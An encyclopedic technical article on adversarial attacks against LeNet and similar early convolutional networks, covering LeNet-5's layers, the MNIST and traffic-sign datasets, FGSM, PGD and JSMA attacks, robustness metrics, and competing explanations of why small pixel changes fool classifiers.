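# Adversarial attacks on LeNet and other early convolutional networks for digits and traffic signs

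## The networks, image sets and attacks

LeNet is a family of small convolutional neural networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed between 1988 and 1998 to recognise handwritten digits. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image and combines their responses over several layers to classify the image. From 1996 the company NCR used a LeNet in cheque-reading machines for banks, which processed about 20 million cheques a day, a tenth of all cheques in the United States, according to a 2001 estimate. In 2011 networks of the same general design classified German traffic signs about as accurately as people did.

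An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it while a person still reads it correctly. From 2013 onwards, researchers worked out how to compute such alterations for neural networks, and LeNet became one of their usual targets because it is small and quick to train. Their results do not always agree on how badly the early networks fail or whether later architectures resist attacks better. Some of the disagreement arises because "LeNet" names several different networks and because the failure rate depends heavily on how large a change the attacker may make.

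### LeNet-5, layer by layer

Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner described LeNet-5, the best-known member of the family, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). The network takes a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, in which the digit fills at most the central 20 by 20. The margin is wide so that the end of a stroke or a corner can fall in the middle of the patch to which the highest feature detectors respond.

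C1, the first layer, has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of 25 pixel values and adds a constant, called the bias. The filter's 28 by 28 results form a "feature map". Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs only 6 × 26 = 156 parameters for its 122,304 connections. Weight sharing also means that when a stroke moves two pixels to the right, its trace in the feature map shifts by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged.

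S2 is a subsampling layer that halves the width and height of each feature map and blurs the exact position of each feature. Each of its units adds up a block of four neighbouring values from one map, multiplies the sum by a trainable coefficient and adds a bias. C3 has 16 filters, most of which cover only three or four of the six maps from S2. LeCun and his co-authors restricted the connections partly to save computation but mainly to make different filters learn different features. After a second subsampling layer, two densely connected layers (C5 and F6) reduce everything to 84 numbers.

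| Layer | Operation | Output | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6 filters, 5×5 | 6 maps, 28×28 | 6 × 26 = 156 |
| S2 | 2×2 averaging | 6 maps, 14×14 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| C3 | 16 filters, 5×5, over 3, 4 or 6 maps | 16 maps, 10×10 | 6 × 76 + 9 × 101 + 151 = 1,516 |
| S4 | 2×2 averaging | 16 maps, 5×5 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
| C5 | 120 filters, 5×5, over all 16 maps | 120 values | 120 × 401 = 48,120 |
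| F6 | full connection | 84 values | 84 × 121 = 10,164 |
| Output | distance to 10 fixed patterns | 10 values | none |
| Total | | | 60,000 |

C5 and F6 contain about 97% of the network's parameters, so the convolutional part contains only a small share.

Up to F6, each unit passes its weighted sum a through a squashing function, f(a) = A · tanh(S · a), where A is 1.7159 and S sets the slope at the origin. The curve is steep near zero and flattens out for large positive or negative sums. The output layer is the part a modern reader will find odd. For each digit the designers drew a stylised picture on a 7 by 12 grid (hence the 84 units in F6), coded it as +1s and −1s, and had the output unit compute the squared distance between that pattern w and the state x of F6:

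yᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − wᵢⱼ)²

The network outputs the class with the smallest distance. LeCun preferred such units partly because each responds only within a bounded region. An input that resembles no character therefore tends to be far from every pattern, and the system can reject it.

LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of 10,000 test digits, compared with 12% for a plain linear classifier. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted digits to the 60,000 training images reduced the error rate to 0.8%, or 82 digits, some of which are ambiguous to people too. The distortions were shifts, changes of scale, squeezes and slants, all of which occur naturally in handwriting. Neither the architecture nor this training addressed changes to individual pixels chosen to make the network fail.

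### What later papers call LeNet

Attack papers rarely use the network in that table. Most builders of a "LeNet" in the deep-learning era kept the outline, two convolutional stages followed by fully connected layers, and swapped the components. In place of the squashing function they used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, a). In place of averaging they used max-pooling, which keeps the largest of four values. And in place of the distance-based output they used softmax, which turns the ten final scores Z (the "logits") into probabilities:

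pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

The number of filters also varies. Some studies keep the original 6 and 16, and others use 20 and 50. A modernised LeNet-5 with 6 and 16 filters, every C3 filter covering all six maps, and a softmax output has 61,706 parameters. A common version for 28 by 28 images, with 20 and 50 filters and a hidden layer of 500 units, has 431,080, seven times as many. The name has stayed in use despite these differences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested their attack on "LeNet" in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, and Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) listed a LeNet among their five test architectures in *PASA*, a paper on detecting attacks.

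These substitutions could matter because the attacks below follow gradients. A unit on the flat part of the tanh curve passes almost no gradient back, while an active ReLU passes it back undiminished. Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a softmax network can give some digit a high probability even for an input that LeNet-5 might have placed far from all ten patterns. Results for a ReLU and softmax LeNet therefore do not establish how the 1998 network would have performed, and two papers on "LeNet" may report different results simply because the networks differed.

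### The digits and the signs

The digit experiments use MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that LeCun and his co-authors assembled from two collections of the US standards institute NIST. Census employees wrote the digits in one collection, and high-school students wrote the messier digits in the other. NIST had meant the first collection for training and the second for testing. LeCun's group mixed them so that test scores would not depend on who wrote which set, and divided the 500 students so that no student's handwriting appears in both the training and test sets. The original digits were black and white. The group shrank each one to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, which produced grey levels along the edges of the strokes, and then centred it in a 28 by 28 image (784 pixels). Attack papers usually rescale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and the budgets below use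 that scale.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a harder and messier set. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) took its 51,840 images, in 43 classes, from about ten hours of video they recorded while driving in daylight. A passing car films the same sign many times, so they kept 30 evenly spaced images of each physical sign and put all 30 in the same subset to keep near-copies of training images out of the test set. The classes differ in size, and speed limits make up a third of the data. Images range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, according to the benchmark's host, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum. They must be rescaled for a network with a fixed input size, so an attacker who alters the network's input changes the rescaled pixels, not the ones the camera recorded.

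Pierre Sermanet and LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, adapted the LeNet design to these signs. Their network keeps the two stages of convolution and pooling and takes a 32 by 32 input. LeNet-5 passes only the last stage's output to the dense layers, but Sermanet and LeCun also passed on the first stage's features, so the classifier receives fine local detail, such as the digits inside a speed limit, alongside features that cover more of the sign. They also added a step that normalises each response against its neighbours. They discarded colour and used contrast-normalised grey images. They enlarged the training set fivefold with small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, much as LeCun had done with digits.

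The multi-scale network came second in the online phase of the 2011 competition with 98.97% accuracy and reached 98.31% in the final phase. The two phases used different test sets. The online test images later became part of the training data, and the final phase used 12,630 new ones. On the final test images, Stallkamp and colleagues measured an average of 98.84% for 32 people and 99.22% for the best individual. A committee of larger convolutional networks from another team scored higher than both, at 99.46%. The multi-scale network was weakest on signs that end a restriction, at 94.44% against 98.89% for the average person. The top entry on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's public leaderboard is a later convolutional network at 99.71%, only 1.4 percentage points above this 2011 descendant of LeNet on unaltered images.

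Studies of American signs use LISA, which is much smaller. UC San Diego's *The LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 sign types, with 7,855 annotated signs on 6,610 video frames. Some frames are in colour and some in grey, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. Each type has about 167 examples on average, but many have far fewer, so researchers often keep only the 16 or so most common types. *Detection of US Traffic Signs*, by Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), presented an extension that almost doubled the dataset's size, so the name "LISA" does not identify the exact data used, just as "LeNet" does not identify the exact network. Two small classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, later became the usual targets for attacks on signs.

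### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Papernot and colleagues sorted attackers by what they know. The strongest attacker has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attack in their paper needs the architecture and the weights but not the data. Weaker attackers have only a similar data set, can only submit inputs and observe the answers, or have only a collection of past inputs and outputs. Most later papers use just two terms, "white-box" for attackers who know the weights and can compute the model's gradients, and "black-box" for those who know nothing about the model's internals. Bhusal and colleagues add "grey-box" for partial knowledge. One option for a black-box attacker is to train a substitute network, attack that, and hope that the altered images also fool the target, an effect called transfer.

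Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, such as reading a 7 as any other digit. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Targeted attacks are harder and generally need larger changes to the image, so success rates for the two kinds are not interchangeable.

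The third condition is how much the attacker may change. Write x for the original image, x* for the altered one and F for the classifier. An untargeted attack on a correctly classified image then looks for an x* with F(x*) ≠ F(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget and the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Three norms dominate the literature. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. They can rank the same alterations in quite different orders, as three changes to a 784-pixel digit show:

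| Change to the digit | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| ten pixels by 0.5 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| one pixel by 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The faint change to the whole image is the smallest of the three by L∞ and the largest by L0 and L2. Each norm is only a rough proxy for whether a person can still read the image. For example, shifting a digit one pixel sideways barely affects a reader but is a large change by every measure in the table. Image size also matters. Changing every value by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 2.8 on an MNIST digit and about 5.5 on a colour sign of 32 by 32 pixels, so the same L2 limit allows a smaller change per value on the sign.

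An attacker can either look for the most damaging change within a fixed budget or choose a wrong answer and look for the smallest change that produces it. Papernot and colleagues took the second approach. FGSM and PGD, the two attacks that recur most often in the experiments, use the first.

### FGSM and PGD

Both attacks use the gradient computation from training. To train a network, a programmer defines a loss J that is high when the network gives the right class y a low score, and computes how J changes with each weight. The computation runs backwards through the layers and gives the derivative of J with respect to each layer's inputs as well as its weights. The first layer's inputs are the pixels, so the computation can also give the derivative of J with respect to every pixel. Training uses the gradients to change the weights and lower the loss, and Papernot and colleagues observe that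 the early attacks used the same gradients to change the image instead.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

x* = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)) )

Here ∇ₓ J(x, y) is the list of pixel derivatives, "sign" reduces each of them to +1, −1 or 0, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Suppose a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke has value 0.40, the budget ε is 0.10, and the derivative is −0.02, so lowering the pixel's value slightly raises the loss. FGSM moves the pixel to 0.30. It would do the same if the derivative were −2, because only the sign counts. A pixel at 0.95 with a positive derivative would go to 1.05, and clipping would bring it back to 1. Every pixel with a nonzero derivative changes by the full ε unless clipping limits the change. The next section explains why so many small changes add up to a large effect.

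For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes t more likely.

FGSM relies on an approximation: it treats the loss as a straight slope between the original image and the edge of the budget. The slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to what lies 0.10 away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

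xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest permitted value and keeps it between 0 and 1. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Without the random start, the procedure is called the basic iterative method (BIM). Auto-PGD is a later version that depends less on the attacker's choice of α.

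For the pixel at 0.40, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.03, the permitted range is 0.30 to 0.50. If PGD's random start puts the pixel at 0.35, a negative derivative moves it to 0.32 in the first step. If the derivative is still negative, the second step moves it to 0.29, and projection returns it to 0.30, the same value FGSM reached. But all the other pixels have moved too, and because the loss depends on pixels in combination, the derivative for this one may now be positive. In that case the third step moves it to 0.33, and it may continue towards 0.50. FGSM can't make this correction because it computes its direction only once.

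At the same budget, PGD should lower the network's accuracy at least as much as FGSM. Both search the same box of permitted images, but FGSM tries only one of them. FGSM is a special case of PGD with one step, α equal to ε and no random start. PGD cannot do worse than FGSM on any image if the attacker runs it from several starting points, includes the FGSM image among the candidates and keeps any candidate that fools the network.

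A particular run of PGD has no such guarantee. Five steps of 0.01 cannot move a pixel more than 0.05 from its starting value, even if ε is larger. A very large α makes the pixels bounce between the edges of the box. The gradients may be close to zero or point the wrong way. An attacker who keeps only the image with the highest loss can also miss a success, because an image the network gets right can have a higher loss than one it gets wrong. If the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, its answer is right and the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.92. If it gives the right digit 0.45 and one other digit 0.55, its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. When a paper reports that FGSM did clearly more damage than PGD at the same ε, the most likely explanation is that PGD was set up badly, and the paper's PGD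 figures are then of little use for judging the network.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of altered images that produce the error the attacker wanted. For untargeted attacks, one generally falls as the other rises, but the denominators can differ. Suppose a network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 test digits correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 7,920 of those. Robust accuracy is 1,980 out of 10,000, or 19.8%. The success rate is 80% if it covers only images the network originally classified correctly, and 80.2% if it counts every image that ends up misclassified. The gap is wider for weaker classifiers. If accuracy is 80% before the attack, the broader definition counts a fifth of the images as successes even if they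 are unaltered. For targeted attacks, neither measure can be calculated from the other, because an image that the attacker wanted labelled as a 3 but the network mislabels as an 8 lowers robust accuracy and still counts as a failed attack.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate are hard to interpret without the attack's budget, ε. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. Any classifier must then give every image the same label, which is right for about one digit in ten. Between these two budgets, an ordinary network can have almost any robust accuracy depending on ε, so a 95% attack success rate reported without ε is of little use. To be usable, either figure needs the norm, the budget and the pixel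 scale (an ε of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 is 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1). Results for PGD also need the number and size of the steps.

For attacks that search for the smallest change, the size of that change is more informative than the success rate, which is often close to 100% on any network because the change has no fixed limit. Papernot and colleagues reported a 97.10% success rate on their LeNet, with changes to an average of 4.02% of the input pixels, or about 32 of the 784.

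## First attacks on digit classifiers and why small changes suffice

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to find a small change that made the network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The method was slow because it had to solve a new optimisation problem for each image, but it found adversarial examples reliably.

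The digit classifiers in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) were fully connected, with no convolutional layers, so their MNIST results do not describe LeNet directly. The paper also reported that images altered to fool one network often fooled others that had different layer sizes or had been trained on different digit images. This was the more surprising result, because a flaw specific to one set of weights should disappear when someone trains a new network from scratch.

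Szegedy's group offered only an analogy as an explanation. They suggested that misclassified images might sit in tiny pockets, so improbable that a test set never contains an image from one, yet so numerous that every image has one nearby. Rational numbers are similar, in that a number drawn at random from the real line is almost surely irrational but has rationals as close to it as you like. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the analogy doesn't explain why training should produce such pockets.

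### Digits attacked in a single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with FGSM, which needs one gradient computation per image. For MNIST they set ε to 0.25, a large budget that gives the change an L2 length of 7 if every pixel moves by the full amount. They argued that a classifier should cope with changes of this size because MNIST pixels represent either "ink" or "no ink", and that people can easily read the altered digits.

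| Digit classifier | Error rate at ε = 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s only | 99% | not given |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Deep Boltzmann machine (a generative model) | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network (no hidden layer) | 55.4% | 1.2% |

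Before the attack, the logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% and the Boltzmann machine 0.88%. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The one in the table worked on the "permutation-invariant" version of MNIST, which treats the pixels as an unordered list, so it had no convolutional layers either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a convolutional maxout network, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 0.1 it misclassified 87.15% of the altered photographs, with 96.6% average confidence in its wrong answers. Neither this paper nor the 2013 one reports an attack on a convolutional digit classifier.

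The last row of the table is relevant to the original LeNet-5, whose distance-based output units are also of the RBF (radial basis function) type. The small RBF network still misread more than half of the attacked digits, but its confidence in those answers averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits, so a system that rejected uncertain inputs would have caught most of the errors. This protection does not necessarily extend to LeNet-5, because its output units work on computed features, which an attacker can change through the layers below. Goodfellow's group tried to build deeper networks from RBF units but could not get them to fit the training data well while resisting the attack.

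### How often the altered digits fooled other networks

Goodfellow's group tested two simpler classifiers on digits that had fooled a maxout network. The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong answer on 54.6% of the digits, and on 84.6% of those that both misread, which implies that it misread about 65% of all the digits (54.6/84.6). For the RBF network, the figures were 16.0% and 54.3%, which implies that it misread about 29%. These error rates include some digits that the simpler classifiers would have misread anyway.

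Attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. The group trained a second maxout network partly on FGSM images, which cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Digits altered to fool the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while digits altered to fool the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Oddly, the transferred attack on the adversarially trained network (19.6%) did slightly more damage than the white-box attack on it (17.9%). The most likely reason is that a single gradient step no longer found the most damaging change to that network, in which case 17.9% understates how vulnerable it was.

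Averaging the predictions of twelve maxout networks did not help much either. When the attacker computed the change from only one of them, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the digits.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that the pockets were unnecessary and that ordinary linear behaviour was enough. Take a classifier that computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

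and chooses one class if s is positive and the other if it is negative. The derivative of s with respect to pixel i is simply the weight wᵢ. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight.

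Suppose a digit has 784 pixels, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1. If each pixel changes by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, it contributes only 0.005, but together the pixels move the score by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.1 at random, most contributions cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. The deliberate change therefore moves the score by 28 of these standard deviations, although it changes each pixel by the same amount.

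If the classifier is a logistic regression, the attack lowers the score from 2 to −1.92 and the probability from 88% to 13%. Random noise of the same size usually leaves the probability between 85% and 91%. Clipping weakens the attack somewhat, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and a pixel at 0 cannot get any darker. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, clipping removes about half of the attack's effect. The score would then fall by about 2 instead of 3.92, which would still bring this digit to the edge of the other class.

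Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes training easier. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and they set up tanh networks so that most units work on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how close to linear a maxout network is by tracking its ten class scores as they varied ε along a single attack direction. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay only in tiny pockets of the input space, the wrong answers would have come and gone as ε changed.

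A second check was to train on noisy digits, which should give little protection if random changes cancel. Maxout networks trained on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM digits, depending on the type of noise, about as many as the ordinary network. The linear account also fits the transfer results, because classifiers trained on the same task with similar data learn similar weights, so changing a digit in a direction that fools one tends to fool the others.

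### The boundary-tilting objection

Goodfellow's argument depends on the shift ε · m · n growing with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score grows too. If an image has four times as many pixels and the weights keep their size and pattern, the attack shifts the score four times as far. The score on an ordinary image is also four times as large, so the extra pixels don't help the attacker.

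They tested this on 3s and 7s with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. One SVM classified the ordinary 28 by 28 pixel digits, and another classified the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation. Both had a 2.7% error rate. To make 99% of the test digits misclassified, the attack needed changes with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, that is 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the change per pixel was almost the same even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

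Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem that a linear classifier solves without having adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly, so the only efficient way to change its classification is to turn the right half grey, and a person would then also place the image between the classes. This shows that a linear classifier with 10,000 input pixels does not necessarily have adversarial examples.

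Their own explanation concerns directions in which the data barely vary. For example, a pixel near the edge of the frame may be almost always black. A classifier can give that pixel a very large weight with almost no loss of accuracy, because the weight multiplies zero on nearly every real digit. But an attacker who brightens the pixel slightly changes the score a lot. The boundary between the classes has tilted towards the data along a direction in which the data barely vary. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along the tilt direction than across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but reduces their distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

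Regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier may fit individual training images, controlled the tilt in their MNIST experiments. They measured the tilt as the angle from the simplest linear classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 with the weakest. At the weak end the SVM overfitted, with its error rate approaching zero on training digits but rising on test digits. Under strong regularisation, the changes needed to fool the SVM resembled a blurred 3 minus a blurred 7, while under weak regularisation they looked like faint random noise, as they do on large image networks.

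A classifier with good test accuracy could still have a strongly tilted boundary. After Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance, the boundary of an SVM with a test error of only 1.2% was tilted by about 86 degrees, because the rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary.

I don't think these results refute the linear account for deep networks, because they cover only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin present the extension to deep networks as a hypothesis.

 

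Transfer is also hard for Tanay and Griffin to explain. If the tilt comes from overfitting particular training images, networks trained on different sets of digit images should tilt in different directions, but Szegedy's group found that adversarial examples often transferred between such networks. Shared low-variance directions might explain some of this, since all sets of digit images have dark corners, but Tanay and Griffin did not test that. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on attacked images works by removing the tilt.

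### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the growth rate in the linear account. Their co-author Léon Bottou was also one of the designers of LeNet-5. Programmers start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, because otherwise the signals would grow from layer to layer. The shift ε · m · n then grows as √n. In the worked example, doubling the width and height of the digit gives:

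| Digit | Weight size | Shift from the attack | Standard deviation from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 0.05 | 3.92 | 0.14 |
| 56 × 56, same weights | 0.05 | 15.68 | 0.28 |
| 56 × 56, weights shrunk by √4 | 0.025 | 7.84 | 0.14 |

This also answers part of Tanay and Griffin's objection. If the weights are random, an ordinary image's contributions to the score mostly cancel, so its score stays about the same size as the image grows, while the attack's contributions all add up. If the weights form a smooth template of a 3 or a 7, the ordinary image's contributions add up too, and the attacker's advantage stays constant. So the disagreement is about whether a trained network's weights are more like random weights or a smooth template.

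Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth holds for untrained networks of dense and convolutional layers with ReLU units, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on size, but the gradients, and with them the vulnerability to PGD, still grew roughly as √n. Stronger training against PGD flattened this growth until it disappeared, at about the point where accuracy on unaltered images began to fall.

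That last result may reconcile the two experiments on enlarged images. Tanay and Griffin's SVM was heavily regularised (they note that less regularisation would have lowered its error rate), and the size effect also vanished in the convolutional networks under heavy regularisation. Harris Drucker and LeCun proposed the remedy, penalising large input gradients during training, in 1991 as a way to improve accuracy on new images. Simon-Gabriel's group showed that, to a first approximation, this penalty is equivalent to training on small L2 attacks.

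Enlarging a small image adds pixels but no detail, so it is an artificial test. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution colour images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three image sets, with and without defences, and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. On photographs of vegetable seeds, fooling an adversarially trained EfficientNet (a modern convolutional network) on 90% of images required a typical change of 0.026 per pixel value at 64 pixels per side and 0.005 at 400. The required change fell by a factor of 5.5, close to the 6.25 that the square-root rule gives. With JPEG compression as the defence, it fell by a factor of only 2.1, so the evidence that attacks get easier with resolution is stronger than the evidence for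 how quickly they do.

The cause of adversarial examples remains unsettled. Some mathematicians have argued that they are inevitable for any classifier in high dimensions, provided each class spreads smoothly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found these classes far too concentrated for those proofs to apply. They leave open whether the cause is the networks' architecture or the interaction between geometry and data.

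Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the number of independent directions in which the images that a network confidently assigns to one class can vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. A set of images that varies in nearly every direction lies close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets varied in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy. This measure might help explain differences between networks that classify the same images, which image size alone cannot, though a correlation across 18 networks does not establish the cause.

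### Predictions for a small network on digits

Under the square-root rule, networks that take small images should be somewhat harder to attack. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit, so an attacker should need a change about 14 times larger per pixel on the digit. A later section compares this prediction with the measured gap between digits and object photographs. A colour traffic sign of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a sign network should still withstand about half the change per pixel that a digit network can. These predictions assume the networks are otherwise alike, but digits and photographs differ in much more than size. For example, digits are ink on a blank background, and this high contrast should make them even harder to attack.

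On the boundary tilting account, the size of the change needed to fool a classifier depends on its training and on unused directions in the data. MNIST has many such directions because the margins of its images are nearly always blank. A LeNet's boundary can tilt along them less freely than a fully connected network's, because the LeNet's shared filters cannot single out one corner pixel. But its dense layers have separate weights for each position, so some tilting is still possible. If this account is right, a LeNet with strong regularisation should withstand larger changes than the same LeNet without it, even at equal accuracy and image size.

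The two accounts differ most on architecture. Simon-Gabriel's theorem implies that the arrangement of layers hardly matters before training, so a deeper network should be about as easy to fool as a LeNet on the same digits. But the theorem does not cover the tanh units of the 1998 LeNet-5 or residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose skip connections carry signals past some of the layers. LeNet-5's averaging layers should also reduce the gradients somewhat. More recent proofs, such as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), deal with convolutional networks directly, but they assume random weights and so do not cover a trained LeNet.

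## Changing a few pixels to fool LeNet

The attacks described so far changed nearly every pixel a little, and the digit networks they fooled had no convolutional layers. In 2015 Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet by changing a few pixels to the limit of their range. They used the common version, which has two convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, with pooling after each layer, followed by 500 hidden units and ten outputs. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

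Later papers call this method the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. It is a targeted attack designed to keep the L0 norm (the number of changed pixels) small.

### The forward derivative

FGSM needs one derivative per pixel, that of the loss. Papernot's group instead computed how every output of the network changes with every pixel:

∇F(x) = [ ∂Fⱼ(x) / ∂xᵢ ]

With 784 pixels and ten outputs, this is a table of 7,840 derivatives. It is the Jacobian, which Papernot's group called the forward derivative because they computed it from the first layer onwards. An attacker who has the weights can do the same calculation, since a unit's derivative at each layer is the weighted sum of the previous layer's derivatives, multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function.

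They illustrated the idea with a network of two inputs, two hidden units and one output, trained to compute the logical AND. The output should be 1 only if both inputs round to 1. For the input (1, 0.37), the second value rounds to 0 and the network's output is 0.11, which is correct. For (1, 0.43), the right answer is still 0, but the output is 0.95. A change of 0.06 in one input moved the output by 0.84 because the network had learned to switch at about 0.4 instead of 0.5.

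The derivative is large only in a narrow band around that switch. Near (1, 0) it is almost zero, so a small change there barely affects the output. An attacker can therefore use the forward derivative to see which inputs are worth changing, without trying them all.

### Choosing the pixels

Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer t. A useful pixel is one that, when brightened, raises the score of t and lowers the combined score of the other nine digits. For pixel i, let a be the derivative of t's score and b the sum of the derivatives of the other nine scores. The pixel's saliency is then

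S(i) = a · |b| if a > 0 and b < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The scores are logits because softmax probabilities gave extreme derivatives that made the map less accurate. Probabilities add up to one, so raising one lowers the rest, but logits can all rise together, so the formula has to check b separately.

Very few single pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails alone, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, pass easily. Scoring pairs takes more computing time, since an MNIST digit has 306,936 possible pairs.

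The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, removes them from consideration, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the class the attacker chose, when no pixels remain, or when it reaches a distortion limit. Papernot's group set the limit at 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels. Higher limits hardly improved the success rate.

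### Success rates and pixel counts

A first trial used one image of each of the ten digits and set no limit on the number of pixels changed. The attack succeeded for all 90 pairs of original and target digit, changing between two and 108 pixels.

The main experiment made 270,000 attempts, altering each of 30,000 MNIST digits to make LeNet classify it as each of the nine other digits. Within the limit, 97.10% of attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. The success rate was 97.05% on both training and test digits, so the network was no harder to fool on images it had been trained on.

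A second version of the attack darkens pixels, erasing parts of the strokes instead of adding specks. It succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changed about 28 pixels per success. Papernot and colleagues suggested that removing ink leaves the network less information to misread. A simpler explanation may be that a digit image has far more blank pixels to fill than inked ones to erase.

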